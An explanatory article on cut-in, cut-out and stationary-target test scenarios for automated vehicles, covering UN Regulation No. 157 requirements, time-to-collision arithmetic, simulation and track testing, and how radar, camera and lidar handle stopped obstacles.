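# Cut-in, cut-out and stationary-target scenarios in automated-driving safety tests

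## What are cut-in, cut-out and stationary-target scenarios?

Cut-in, cut-out and stationary-target scenarios are traffic situations that engineers and regulators use to test whether an automated vehicle can avoid hitting something ahead of it. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane just in front. In a cut-out, the vehicle in front leaves the lane and exposes something slower or stopped. In a stationary-target test, a stopped vehicle, person or object stands in the lane in plain view. The automated vehicle must slow or stop in time in all three, but the amount of warning it gets varies considerably. Regulators first standardised the scenarios for motorways. The main text is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the approval rules for systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver.

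### The situations as the ego vehicle meets them

Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. At the start of a cut-in, it is driving in its own lane and gaining on a slower vehicle in the next one. The slower vehicle drifts towards the lane marking, crosses it and settles in front, suddenly leaving the ego vehicle with a much shorter gap than it was keeping. The speed difference matters as much as the gap, because a vehicle that cuts in at the ego vehicle's speed leaves a gap that is short but does not shrink. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024), a simulation study from the German Aerospace Centre, includes the ego vehicle's higher speed in its definition of a cut-in. The system has to recognise early whether the other vehicle is changing lanes or just wandering within its own, because it does not brake until it is sure.

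In a cut-out scenario, the ego vehicle follows another vehicle at a steady distance and can see little or nothing past it. The driver in front notices a stopped car and swerves late into the next lane, and only then does the stopped car come into view. The same lane change would be harmless on an empty road, so the test depends on the hidden car. Even if the ego vehicle has kept a proper distance, it may have too little road left to stop, because safe following distances are based on the vehicle in front also needing room to stop.

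In a stationary-target scenario, the object is in the lane for the whole approach, so nothing changes suddenly. The system has to detect the object from far enough away and determine that it is in the lane rather than beside or above the lane.

A fourth scenario, lead-vehicle deceleration, usually appears alongside these. The vehicle ahead stays in its lane and brakes, and in the United Nations track test it brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The regulation groups this scenario with cut-in and cut-out as "traffic critical", meaning that each can occur in conditions where the automated vehicle may be unable to avoid a collision. It does not include stationary obstacles in that group. A separate paragraph requires the system to stop before hitting a stopped vehicle or person in the lane, or anything else blocking it, from any speed up to the maximum at which the system may operate.

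Cut-ins are treated separately from obstacles in plain view because another driver can cut in so close that braking would not prevent a collision. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore uses a simulated careful driver to distinguish avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. A collision with an obstacle in plain view should be avoidable, since the manufacturer decides how fast the system may approach it. The regulation ties the declared maximum speed to the distance at which the sensors can reliably recognise a target, so a system with a short detection range has to drive more slowly.

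### Driver assistance and automated driving

A failed test means different things depending on whether the human or the system was supposed to be driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers driver assistance systems that continuously steer and control speed while a human supervises. It recognises that these systems cannot handle every situation and keeps the driver responsible throughout. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Only an ADS may allow the driver to disengage.

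If a car with a driver assistance system hits the stopped car in a cut-out test, the crash shows a limit beyond which the human has to brake. That is useful to know, and the limit may be acceptable if drivers know about it too. Regulation No. 171 reflects a concern that the better the system is, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely the driver may supervise it. A driver whose system handles nearly every cut-in could therefore be badly prepared to respond when it misses one.

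When an ADS is driving, the crash is a driving failure by the system. Under the United Nations' Regulation No. 157, an active system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Automated lane keeping systems can ask the person in the seat to take over, but a cut-in or cut-out is over within seconds, so the system has to carry out the emergency manoeuvre itself. By contrast, where an assistance system cannot always be expected to succeed, Regulation No. 171 requires only that it "shall aim to" do so.

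Regulators have kept assisted and fully autonomous driving separate in newer law. In June 2026 a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They include a regulation for ADS approval, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. The new framework excludes assisted driving, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News).

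### Time to collision and time headway

Time to collision (TTC) is one of two measures of closeness used in all these tests. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. If an ego vehicle travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) is 30 m behind a lorry travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s), it closes the gap at 10 m/s, so the TTC is 3 seconds.

Time headway (THW) is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), a gap of 26.7 m gives a THW of 1.6 seconds, the minimum that UN Regulation No. 157 allows for a passenger car at that speed.

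Write d for the gap, v for the ego vehicle's speed and u for the speed of the vehicle ahead. Then:

THW = d / v

TTC = d / (v − u) = THW × v / (v − u)

If both vehicles travel at a constant 60 km/h, the THW is still 1.6 seconds, but there is no finite TTC because the closing speed is zero. If the vehicle ahead is standing still, u is zero and TTC equals THW. If it is moving, but more slowly than the vehicle behind, TTC is longer than THW.

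A driver who tailgates at the same speed as the vehicle ahead appears safe by time-to-collision (TTC) until that vehicle brakes. Time headway (THW) has the opposite weakness, because it does not reflect whether the gap is closing. Before a cut-out, the two moving vehicles normally have the same speed, so the TTC between them carries no information. These limitations presumably explain why one of the driver models in Regulation No. 157 sets the danger threshold at a TTC of 2 seconds for cut-ins but at a THW of 2 seconds for cut-outs.

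*Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, by the developer duongtd23, describes a cut-out scenario for Autoware, an open-source driving system. The ego vehicle follows another vehicle at 50 km/h with a THW of 2 seconds, a gap of 27.8 m. The vehicle ahead is 4 m long, and a stationary obstacle is 14 m beyond it. When the vehicle ahead begins its lane change, the ego vehicle has no finite TTC to it, but is 45.8 m from the obstacle, a TTC of 3.3 seconds at 50 km/h.

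### From a sentence to a runnable test

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed describing scenarios at three levels of detail, because experts who look for hazards need ordinary language, while a test rig needs exact numbers in a machine-readable file. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each a range, if possible with a probability distribution and with conditions that link the parameters. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, and testers can run a scenario only at this level.

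For the cut-in, Alms and colleagues used the ranges in the middle column below. The values on the right are one choice among many.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of ego vehicle | 20–130 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of other vehicle | 10–120 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Sideways speed of other vehicle | 0.1–3 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Gap at the start | 0–60 m | 30 m |

In the concrete version, two cars 1.9 m wide that drive in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide have 1.6 m between their sides. At 1 m/s, the other car needs 1.6 seconds to reach the ego vehicle's path. Meanwhile the ego vehicle gains 11.1 m every second, so without braking the gap falls from 30 m to about 12 m and the TTC to 1.1 seconds. If only the starting gap is changed, to 15 m, the ego vehicle is already partly alongside when the other car arrives, so the two collide side to side rather than front to rear.

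Varying the values across these ranges in steps of 10 km/h, 0.1 m/s and 1 m, with the ego vehicle always faster, gives 142,740 concrete scenarios, and finer steps give more. Menzel and colleagues therefore recommended choosing representative values and combining them. They also pointed out that a test case needs a statement of how the vehicle should behave in addition to a concrete scenario. *The ConScenD Dataset (2021)*, a set of concrete scenarios from recorded German motorway traffic, likewise leaves the outcome open because the scenario fixes what the other vehicles do and the test examines how the ego vehicle responds.

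The levels arose in nearly the reverse order. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), concrete scenarios arose from the need to specify traffic for simulators, and ranges were a natural extension because testers could sample from them. One car manufacturer has since written logical scenarios for automated lane keeping based on a UN regulation.

### What track, simulation and road each contribute

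Only simulation can run a hundred thousand variants of a cut-in, and nobody is hurt when the simulated cars collide. But its results are only as good as its model of the vehicle and the traffic. When Alms and colleagues ran the cut-in in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, 3.3 per cent of the low-speed cases ended in a collision, against 25.5 per cent for the UN regulation's model of a careful human. The lower rate is not evidence of better driving, because SUMO adjusted the car's speed from the moment the other car began to change lanes, without having to recognise the manoeuvre. The software also had no proper way to represent a reaction time.

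On a test track, testers can repeat a manoeuvre with real sensors, brakes and tyres. IRT SystemX (2020), a French research institute, assigned closed sites to testing manoeuvres that would be dangerous on open roads and to checking whether simulation can be trusted. However, each run takes time, the obstacle is often a soft dummy, and the United Nations rules forbid tests that endanger the people involved. If the authority agrees, the manufacturer may instead show in documents that the system would not unreasonably change its behaviour when a collision cannot be avoided.

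Public roads are poorly suited to staging a cut-in but useful for observing how a system behaves the rest of the time. The French institute reserved them for testing ordinary driving and interaction with other road users, and for checking that the system stays within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is meant to work). The three methods test different things, and a global technical regulation listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to use all of them.

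### Where the scenario families came from

These scenarios come partly from driver assistance. Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead, so its developers had to deal with vehicles that brake, leave the lane or enter it. Tests of automatic emergency braking added target cars that stand still, move slowly or slow down. A trace of this remains in the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, which require the pedestrian dummy to suit the sensors of "the AEBS under test", even though an advanced emergency braking system (AEBS) is a different product from a lane keeping system.

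Test scenarios also come from crash statistics. DGITM's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), a review from the French transport ministry, describes about 50 testable scenarios that the US road-safety agency NHTSA published in 2018, based on its 2007 analysis of what vehicles were doing just before they crashed. Crash records help identify dangerous situations, but they are a poor source of the numbers needed for a test because police reports contain no second-by-second speeds or positions. In *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) obtained such numbers for turns at intersections from more than 34 million miles of driving recorded in ordinary people's cars.

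Research projects then gave the scenario families a common structure. Germany's PEGASUS project, which DGITM dates to 2016, developed a way of generating scenarios. Japan's SAKURA project set out to catalogue critical situations by their possible causes, such as road geometry, the environment or the behaviour of other traffic. The Japanese carmakers' association, JAMA, has a chapter on "disturbance scenarios" in its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*. UN Regulation No. 157 also uses the word "disturbance" for its cut-ins, cut-outs and decelerations, which suggests the two are related. BSI's edition of the international standard for scenario-based evaluation, *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, applies to limited-access highways.

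In September 2024 the French ministry asked officials and technical experts to draw up their own scenario lists. They listed the cut-out among the manoeuvres that driving examiners commonly assess, and cut-ins and vehicles stopped in the lane among the most common situations in accident data. The participants had earlier lists to work from, so their agreement with those lists is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

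## What does a cut-in test?

A cut-in mainly tests whether a system can recognise early that another driver is changing lanes. The system must also brake, but it seldom has to brake hard if it starts in time. Each stage of the manoeuvre requires a different ability, and a weakness at one stage leaves less time for the next.

### From the first drift to the restored gap

At first the other car only drifts within its own lane. This stage tests tracking, because the system has to measure small sideways movements of a vehicle that may be tens of metres away. It also has to avoid changing its own speed in response while those movements stay within the normal range.

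If the drift continues in one direction, a lane change becomes the more likely explanation. A flashing indicator or a slow lorry in front of the other car may support it. The system now has to predict what the other driver will do, although none of its measurements can confirm it yet.

Once a wheel of the other car crosses the lane marking, the system can rely on observation. It has to locate the car correctly relative to the lane lines, which is harder on a bend because a car that stays in its lane still moves sideways across the ego vehicle's field of view.

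The system must then treat the vehicle cutting in as its new lead vehicle, a step engineers call target selection. Before the cut-in, it either followed a vehicle further ahead or had no lead vehicle. If the software assigns each vehicle to the lane that contains the vehicle's centre, it keeps following the old lead vehicle even when almost half of the new one is already in the test vehicle's lane.

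A cut-in tests whether the system brakes in proportion to the danger. It also tests whether the system then restores the following distance smoothly, since the risk of a collision has usually passed by then and there is time to adjust speed gradually.

### Lane change or ordinary drifting?

Prediction is the central ability because it determines how much time the system has left to respond. In the earlier example with lanes 3.5 m wide, the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s. Its side reaches the lane marking after 0.8 seconds, and it reaches the ego vehicle's path after 1.6 seconds. The driver models in United Nations Regulation No. 157 treat the first 0.375 m of sideways movement as normal wandering. A system that recognised the lane change at that point would gain about 0.4 seconds over one that waited for the car to reach the marking. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 120 km/h and the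 other car at 80 km/h, the gap shrinks by nearly 5 m in that time.

Reacting to smaller movements would help, but the system would then also brake for cars that are only drifting. At the same speeds, a car overtaking a motorway column with one lorry every 67 m passes 600 lorries an hour. If its software mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a cut-in, the car brakes unnecessarily every ten minutes on average. Sideways speed helps to distinguish lane changes from drifting, but not always, because a gradual lane change can begin as slowly as a drift.

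Simulations by Alms and colleagues show that much of the difficulty of a cut-in lies in recognising it. In SUMO, the ego vehicle did not have to recognise a lane change before responding, and it never collided when the starting gap was above a certain size, however fast the other car moved sideways. The driver models that first had to recognise the manoeuvre could collide from larger gaps, even when the other car moved across slowly.

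A system can respond to a drift in stages, easing off the power when a lane change looks possible and braking once it looks likely. If the other car stays in its lane, slowing at 0.5 m/s² for one second reduces the system's speed by less than 2 km/h. The regulation has a similar but more general requirement that an automated lane keeping system anticipate vehicles cutting in, with stable and gentle changes of speed.

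### What makes a cut-in easy or hard

The regulation's guidance on critical scenarios defines the starting conditions below, and lists the lead vehicle's deceleration as a further parameter.

| Parameter | Definition | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed (Ve0) | Speed at the start | A higher speed increases the closing speed if the other vehicle's speed stays the same |
| Other vehicle's speed (Vo0) | Speed at the start | A lower speed increases the closing speed |
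| Longitudinal gap (dx0) | Distance from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the other | A shorter gap leaves less room to brake |
| Lateral distance (dy0) | Distance between the facing sides of the two vehicles | A longer distance gives more warning |
| Lateral speed (Vy) | Sideways speed of the other vehicle | A higher speed gives less warning |
| Intruder's acceleration or braking | Change in its forward speed during or after the lane change | Acceleration opens the gap, and braking closes it |

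The two speeds and the gap combine into one useful measure of difficulty, the constant deceleration that the ego vehicle needs to avoid a collision. If the intruder keeps its speed, the ego vehicle has to lose the closing speed v_rel within the gap d:

required deceleration = v_rel² / (2d)

A car travelling at 60 km/h, 10 m behind a car travelling at 40 km/h, must brake at 1.5 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is gentle braking. Halving the gap doubles the required deceleration to 3.1 m/s². Keeping the 10 m gap but doubling the closing speed to 40 km/h quadruples the original figure to 6.2 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

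Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, graded cut-ins in city driving by comparing the required deceleration with how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. About one human response in ten exceeded 1.96 m/s², and about one in a hundred exceeded 4.41 m/s². They took 7.06 m/s² as the limit of tyre grip on a dry road and counted any case that needed harder braking as infeasible.

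Lateral speed has a less regular effect. If the other car moves across slowly enough, the ego vehicle has already gone past and the intruder ends up behind it. Alms and colleagues worked out the boundary on the assumption that neither vehicle changes its forward speed. The ego vehicle gets clear if

dy / Vy > (dx0 + combined length of both vehicles) / v_rel

where dy is the sideways distance that the other car has to cover. With a closing speed of 40 km/h, a gap of 15 m, two 5 m cars and 1.6 m between their sides, the ego vehicle needs 2.25 seconds to get completely past. It succeeds if the other car moves sideways at less than about 0.7 m/s. Between 0.7 and 1.2 m/s the cars collide side to side, and above 1.2 m/s the intruder arrives in front, where the ego vehicle runs into its rear unless it brakes. A slower lane change is therefore not always an easier test, and a set of tests that varies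 only the gap can miss the side collisions altogether.

A harmless cut-in can become dangerous if the intruder brakes. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, reconstructed a human driver's cut-in ahead of one of Waymo's automated cars. When the lane change began, the intruder was 12 m ahead and moving faster than the Waymo car, but it then slowed down. As it entered the lane, the gap was 7.6 m and the Waymo car was closing at 3 m/s, which required a deceleration of only 0.6 m/s². By the end of the lane change, the gap was 5 m, the closing speed was 4.4 m/s and the TTC was 1.1 seconds, and the required deceleration had risen to 1.9 m/s². Three seconds later, the closing speed was about zero and the gap was 5.5 m.

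A cut-in is even harder to handle when the whole line of traffic has to brake hard. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) describes a simulation in which a car cut in ahead of a lorry shortly before the leading vehicle braked hard. The following vehicles made emergency stops, but the lorry hit the car because the gap was short and the lorry's brakes were weaker.

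### The avoidance condition in UN Regulation No. 157

Paragraph 5.2.5.2 of the regulation sets out when an automated lane keeping system must avoid a collision with a cutting-in vehicle. The central condition is:

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The formula comes from ordinary stopping-distance arithmetic. Because the intruder keeps a constant speed, the ego vehicle only has to lose the speed difference and does not have to stop. Suppose that it continues unchanged for a reaction time t and then brakes at a constant rate a. During the reaction time, the gap shrinks by v_rel × t. During braking, the closing speed falls steadily from v_rel to zero. This takes v_rel / a seconds at an average closing speed of v_rel / 2, so the gap shrinks by a further v_rel² / (2a). The vehicles do not touch if the gap d is larger than the two distances together:

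d > v_rel × t + v_rel² / (2a)

Dividing both sides by v_rel turns the left side into the TTC:

TTC > t + v_rel / (2a)

The regulation's formula uses a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². The 0.35 seconds have to cover every delay between the moment of measurement and full braking, including the time the brakes take to build up force.

| | 60 km/h behind 40 km/h | 120 km/h behind 80 km/h |
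|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 5.56 m/s | 11.11 m/s |
| Time allowed for braking | 0.46 s | 0.93 s |
| Time allowed for reaction | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |
| Smallest TTC at which the duty applies | 0.81 s | 1.28 s |
| Corresponding gap | 4.5 m | 14.2 m |

Doubling the closing speed roughly triples the gap, because the reaction distance doubles while the braking distance quadruples. At a given closing speed, the ego vehicle's own speed does not affect the gap. At 120 km/h behind a car travelling at 100 km/h, the limit is again 4.5 m, a time headway of only 0.14 seconds. The formula includes no safety margin, since at the limit the vehicles reach the same speed just as their bumpers meet.

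Because the TTC changes throughout the manoeuvre, the regulation also requires it to be measured when the outside of the intruder's nearest front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m beyond the lane marking, inside the ego vehicle's lane. A car that has come this far is unlikely to be drifting by accident, and testers can identify the crossing consistently. In the example with lanes 3.5 m wide, the intruder moves about 1.1 m sideways to reach the line and is then about 0.5 m from the ego vehicle's path.

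The duty applies only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches that line. This gives the system time to recognise the manoeuvre before the 0.35 seconds begin. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s from the middle of its lane takes 1.1 seconds to reach the line, which is long enough. At 2 m/s it takes only 0.55 seconds, so the duty does not apply. The highest sideways speed that meets the condition in this example is about 1.5 m/s. The condition also excludes a car that is already most of the way across when it comes out from behind a lorry.

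The regulation also assumes that the intruder travels more slowly than the ego vehicle and keeps its forward speed. The simple formula would not hold without this assumption, but real drivers often brake after changing lanes, as the one ahead of the Waymo car did. A neighbouring paragraph requires the system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, except where that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. Neither requirement therefore covers a car that cuts in close and then brakes hard. The system must still act to reduce the risk and has a general duty to avoid preventable collisions, but no formula defines what it must achieve.

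Delegates also negotiated the constants. A United Nations document list from early 2020 includes separate papers on cut-ins from Japan, Germany and OICA, the international association of carmakers. Delegates were still discussing the formula's terms in February 2020, according to the record that accompanies *ALKS* (2020), Germany's submission on the reasons for the cut-in requirement.

The rule sets a fairly low minimum standard. When Alms and colleagues used it as a driver model in simulation, the simulated vehicle collided in 14.9 per cent of low-speed cut-ins and 20.8 per cent of high-speed ones. These figures weight every combination of parameters equally, so they are not crash rates for real traffic. Alms and colleagues concluded that even a simple real system could in some cases do better than the regulation requires, and they could not tell whether the regulators had intended this.

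### Restoring the gap without harsh braking

Even when a collision is avoided, the vehicles are usually too close together afterwards. At 50 km/h the regulation requires a passenger car to keep at least 20.8 m from the vehicle ahead. If a car moves in 7.6 m ahead at the same speed, there is no immediate danger, but the gap is 13.2 m too short. The regulation requires the system to restore the distance at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary. A manoeuvre counts as an emergency only if braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent a collision.

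The ego vehicle can recover the missing distance in about 16 seconds by driving 3 km/h slower than the car ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² would take 2.6 seconds but leave the ego vehicle 37 km/h slower than the traffic around it. The driver behind might not expect such braking, because the cut-in looked harmless.

The effect can also grow as it passes back through the traffic. The regulation calls this "string instability", meaning that a following vehicle amplifies a disturbance in the speed of the vehicle ahead. If the ego vehicle slows by 5 km/h and each driver behind slows by 10 per cent more than the one in front, the tenth follower slows by 13 km/h. In dense traffic, a larger initial drop can bring vehicles further back to a standstill. The regulation therefore requires strategies against significant string instability when the system restores the gap.

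Automated speed control does not remove the problem. *Unveiling Traffic Wave of Linear Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) reports a simulation of a line of vehicles travelling steadily under adaptive cruise control. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the second one, leaving 10 m to the vehicle in front, and this sent a wave through the line. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes an experiment that found string instability, in which speed changes grow from one vehicle to the next, for every vehicle tested. A system that brakes too hard for cut-ins would add to this instability.

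### How current systems respond

Driver assistance systems on sale often respond too weakly to cut-ins. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested five cars in heavy traffic, and its *Active Driving Assistance* (2025) reports that cut-ins were the most common source of trouble. The accompanying fact sheet, *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), lists 199 inadequate responses to cut-ins, an average of one every 8.6 miles or 24 minutes. The human driver intervened in 179 of them. Cut-ins caused more than a third of the 533 problems that the testers recorded, and AAA urged manufacturers to improve how their systems respond.

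These rates depend on how often other drivers cut in during the test, so they do not give the chance of failure in any one cut-in. An intervention also does not prove that a crash would have followed, since a careful test driver brakes before that is certain. But the figures show that drivers of these cars cannot rely on the system to handle cut-ins, even at the low speeds of a traffic jam.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite fault in the open-source system Autoware. They ran 36 simulated cut-ins three times each, at an ego speed of about 30 km/h, and chose more cases from the difficult end of the range. Autoware avoided a collision in all 108 runs, but it overreacted in 88 of them (81 per cent) and left less margin than normal in another 18. Only the other two were in the range that Liu and colleagues classed as normal. After the lane change, Autoware always regained its speed within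 a time typical of human drivers, so overreacting did not cause a long delay.

Liu and colleagues made engineering choices in setting some of the boundaries between normal and overcautious behaviour, and different boundaries would change the percentages. The test also gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles, so Autoware did not have to detect them. The poor match between danger and response therefore arose in prediction, planning or control. A real car would also have sensor errors.

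In a separate set of runs, the other car strayed out of its lane ahead of Autoware. The system again avoided every collision, but this time it left very little margin in 51 per cent of the runs and was extremely cautious in 32 per cent. A system can evidently be too cautious about a full lane change and still respond too little to a car that strays over the line. Making it more cautious in every situation would correct its response to straying cars but make it even more overcautious about full lane changes.

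On real roads, most cut-ins ahead of automated cars require a much milder response. Alhuraish and colleagues compared 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human drivers in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.6 m for the Waymo cars and 9.6 m for the human drivers. In the two seconds after the other vehicle entered the lane, the Waymo cars slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h and the human drivers by 1.4 km/h. In 91.4 per cent of the Waymo cases, the Waymo car was not closing on the other vehicle, so its main task was to restore the gap.

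Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may cut in closer because they expect an automated car to give way. They also argue that drivers approach Waymo cars at a higher closing speed, but by their own definition the figure means that the intruder was faster and pulling away. The reported gaps also call for some caution, because the median smallest distance during the lane change, given as 12.1 m, cannot be larger than the median gap at entry if both figures measure the same distance. The small speed loss is better evidence of how the cars responded, although it cannot show how they would handle a cut-in that needed hard braking.

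An early response can also change the test itself. In *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replayed a cut-in recorded on a German motorway in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The gap at the start of the lane change was 7 m in the recording but about 36 m in the simulation, because Apollo had detected the other car and slowed down. This may have been sensible anticipation, but it meant that Apollo never faced the close cut-in from the recording. To produce one, testers have to control the other car according to the ego vehicle's actual position and speed, as Liu and colleagues did with robotic targets on their test track.

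## What does a stationary target test?

A stationary target tests whether a system can detect an object far ahead, decide that it is real and in the lane, and stop from full speed. Because the object stays still, the system does not have to predict what another driver will do, which is the main difficulty in a cut-in. The task can still be hard because the ego vehicle has to stop completely rather than just slow to another vehicle's speed, and on a motorway it may have to start braking more than 100 m away.

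### Stopping from 130 km/h

The stopping-distance formula for cut-ins applies here too, except that the closing speed is now the ego vehicle's own speed v:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here t is the delay before full braking and a is the deceleration. The table uses a speed of 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and an illustrative delay of 0.5 seconds.

| | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
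| Distance covered during the delay | 18 m | 18 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 109 m | 163 m |
| Stopping distance | 127 m | 181 m |

From 60 km/h, the stopping distance at 6 m/s² is 31 m. The speed in the table is a little more than twice as high, but the stopping distance there is four times as long.

A modest shortfall in detection range can cause a serious crash. A vehicle that detects the stopped car at 100 m instead of 127 m and brakes at 6 m/s² still hits it at 64 km/h, because a braking vehicle loses much of its speed in the last part of the stop. Delayed braking is just as dangerous, since the vehicle travels 36 m during every extra second of checking.

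### How detection range limits the permitted speed

The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping use this arithmetic to limit speed. Paragraph 5.2.4 requires the vehicle to stop for anything blocking the lane, and paragraph 5.2.3.1 ties the declared maximum speed to the forward detection range. That range has to allow for wear over the vehicle's life. A target counts as detected only if the system can generate a control signal in response, so a faint radar echo from further away doesn't count.

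The regulation sets a minimum range for each speed, based on braking at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance shows how much time each range leaves for recognising the object and applying the brakes.

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 63 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 93 m | 0.5 s |
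| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

At 130 km/h, the minimum range is long enough for the 127 m stop in the earlier example but too short for the 181 m one. A system with only the minimum range therefore has to brake for a stopped car at about 5 m/s², the regulation's threshold for an emergency. A manufacturer that wants gentler stops needs a longer range or a lower speed.

The declared maximum applies only in good conditions. The system must choose a maximum operational speed that suits current conditions, which can be much lower. If fog cuts the detection range from 150 m to 75 m, the table allows 90 km/h. If the range stays at 150 m but a slippery road limits braking to 3 m/s², the maximum is about 103 km/h, assuming the same half-second delay. The regulation also requires the system to check itself while driving, for example by confirming that it has detected at least one object at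 the declared range since the vehicle started.

Driver assistance systems do not always link speed to detection in this way. One example is Ford's BlueCruise, which allows supervised hands-free driving on certain American motorways. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph (129 km/h) in the 2022 cars the board investigated, but that above 65 mph (105 km/h) their adaptive cruise control did not slow down for stationary vehicles. The board recommended federal guidelines with maximum speeds based on what a system can do.

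### How radar, cameras and lidar handle stopped objects

Radar measures distance by timing a radio echo, and closing speed by the change in the echo's frequency. The closing speed makes moving traffic easy to pick out. A car travelling at 130 km/h approaches everything fixed to the ground at 130 km/h, but approaches a vehicle ahead travelling at 100 km/h at only 30 km/h. A stopped car has the same closing speed as the signs, bridges, guard rails and manhole covers around it.

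Conventional automotive radar also measures angles coarsely. A hypothetical radar that can only separate objects at least 2° apart could not distinguish two objects 150 m away if they were 5 m apart, which is more than the width of a motorway lane. Many older units cannot measure height at all, and an overhead sign 5 m above the radar and 150 m away is less than 2° above the horizontal. To avoid braking for every bridge, engineers designed many systems to discount returns from stationary objects unless the radar had previously tracked them moving.

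Ford's cruise control followed similar logic even though it combined radar with a camera. NTSB reports that the system classed a vehicle as stationary if its sensors had never detected it moving. Ford said it had suppressed the response to stationary vehicles at high speed because the sensors might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes the same restriction and gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h).

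If a target car drives into position ahead of the ego vehicle and then stops, a radar can track it while it is moving. If the car was parked there from the start, the radar has no earlier movement to track. A system could therefore pass the test with the car that stops and fail with the parked one, although both are in the same place when braking has to begin.

Cameras can distinguish a car from a bridge by appearance, but they do not measure distance directly. At an illustrative resolution of 30 pixels per degree, a car 1.8 m wide covers about 20 pixels at 150 m. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h, the car's image widens by about 3 pixels in half a second when the car is stationary, and by less than 1 pixel when it is moving at 100 km/h in the same direction. The software has to detect this small difference early, despite vibration and changing light. The software may also fail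 to recognise an overturned lorry or fallen load if its training data contained nothing similar.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect an object's shape without identifying the object. With measuring points 0.1° apart, a car at 150 m returns about 40 points, enough to show that something tall is standing on the road. At that distance, a 20 cm high tyre lying flat may fall between two rows of points. Dark surfaces return less light, and fog and spray scatter the pulses, so lidar's range also depends on the target and the weather.

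Newer imaging radars use many more antenna channels, which gives them finer angular resolution and lets them measure height. At a resolution of 1°, such a radar could separate the overhead sign in the earlier example from a car below it. The software then has less reason to discard stationary returns.

A neural network can interpret the measurements by estimating which parts of the road are occupied, rather than searching only for familiar types of object. It can also combine evidence from several sensors over time. This helps with unusual obstacles, but the network still depends on its training data, in which stopped vehicles in fast lanes are rare. The system must still decide whether the combined evidence justifies braking. Ford told the NTSB investigators that emergency braking required high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford would not have expected systems of that generation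 to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

### Missed obstacles and needless braking

Every system needs a threshold for how much evidence justifies braking. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer obstacles but brakes more often for objects that are not in the way. Setting the threshold is difficult because harmless stationary objects far outnumber dangerous ones.

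As an illustration, suppose a car passes two bridges or overhead signs per kilometre and meets one stopped vehicle in its lane every 10,000 km. If the system never misses a stopped vehicle but mistakes one structure in a thousand for an obstacle, it brakes needlessly 20 times for each time it brakes correctly. To make needless braking as rare as justified braking, it would have to misjudge only one structure in 20,000.

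Waiting gives the system better evidence, since an object at 75 m covers four times as many pixels as it does at 150 m. But a car travelling at 130 km/h that waits until 75 m, with the same half-second delay, has to brake at more than 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve. The system therefore has to decide while the evidence is still relatively weak. Ford told NTSB that it chose its design because higher speeds require decisions at longer distances, where the software is more likely to select the wrong target.

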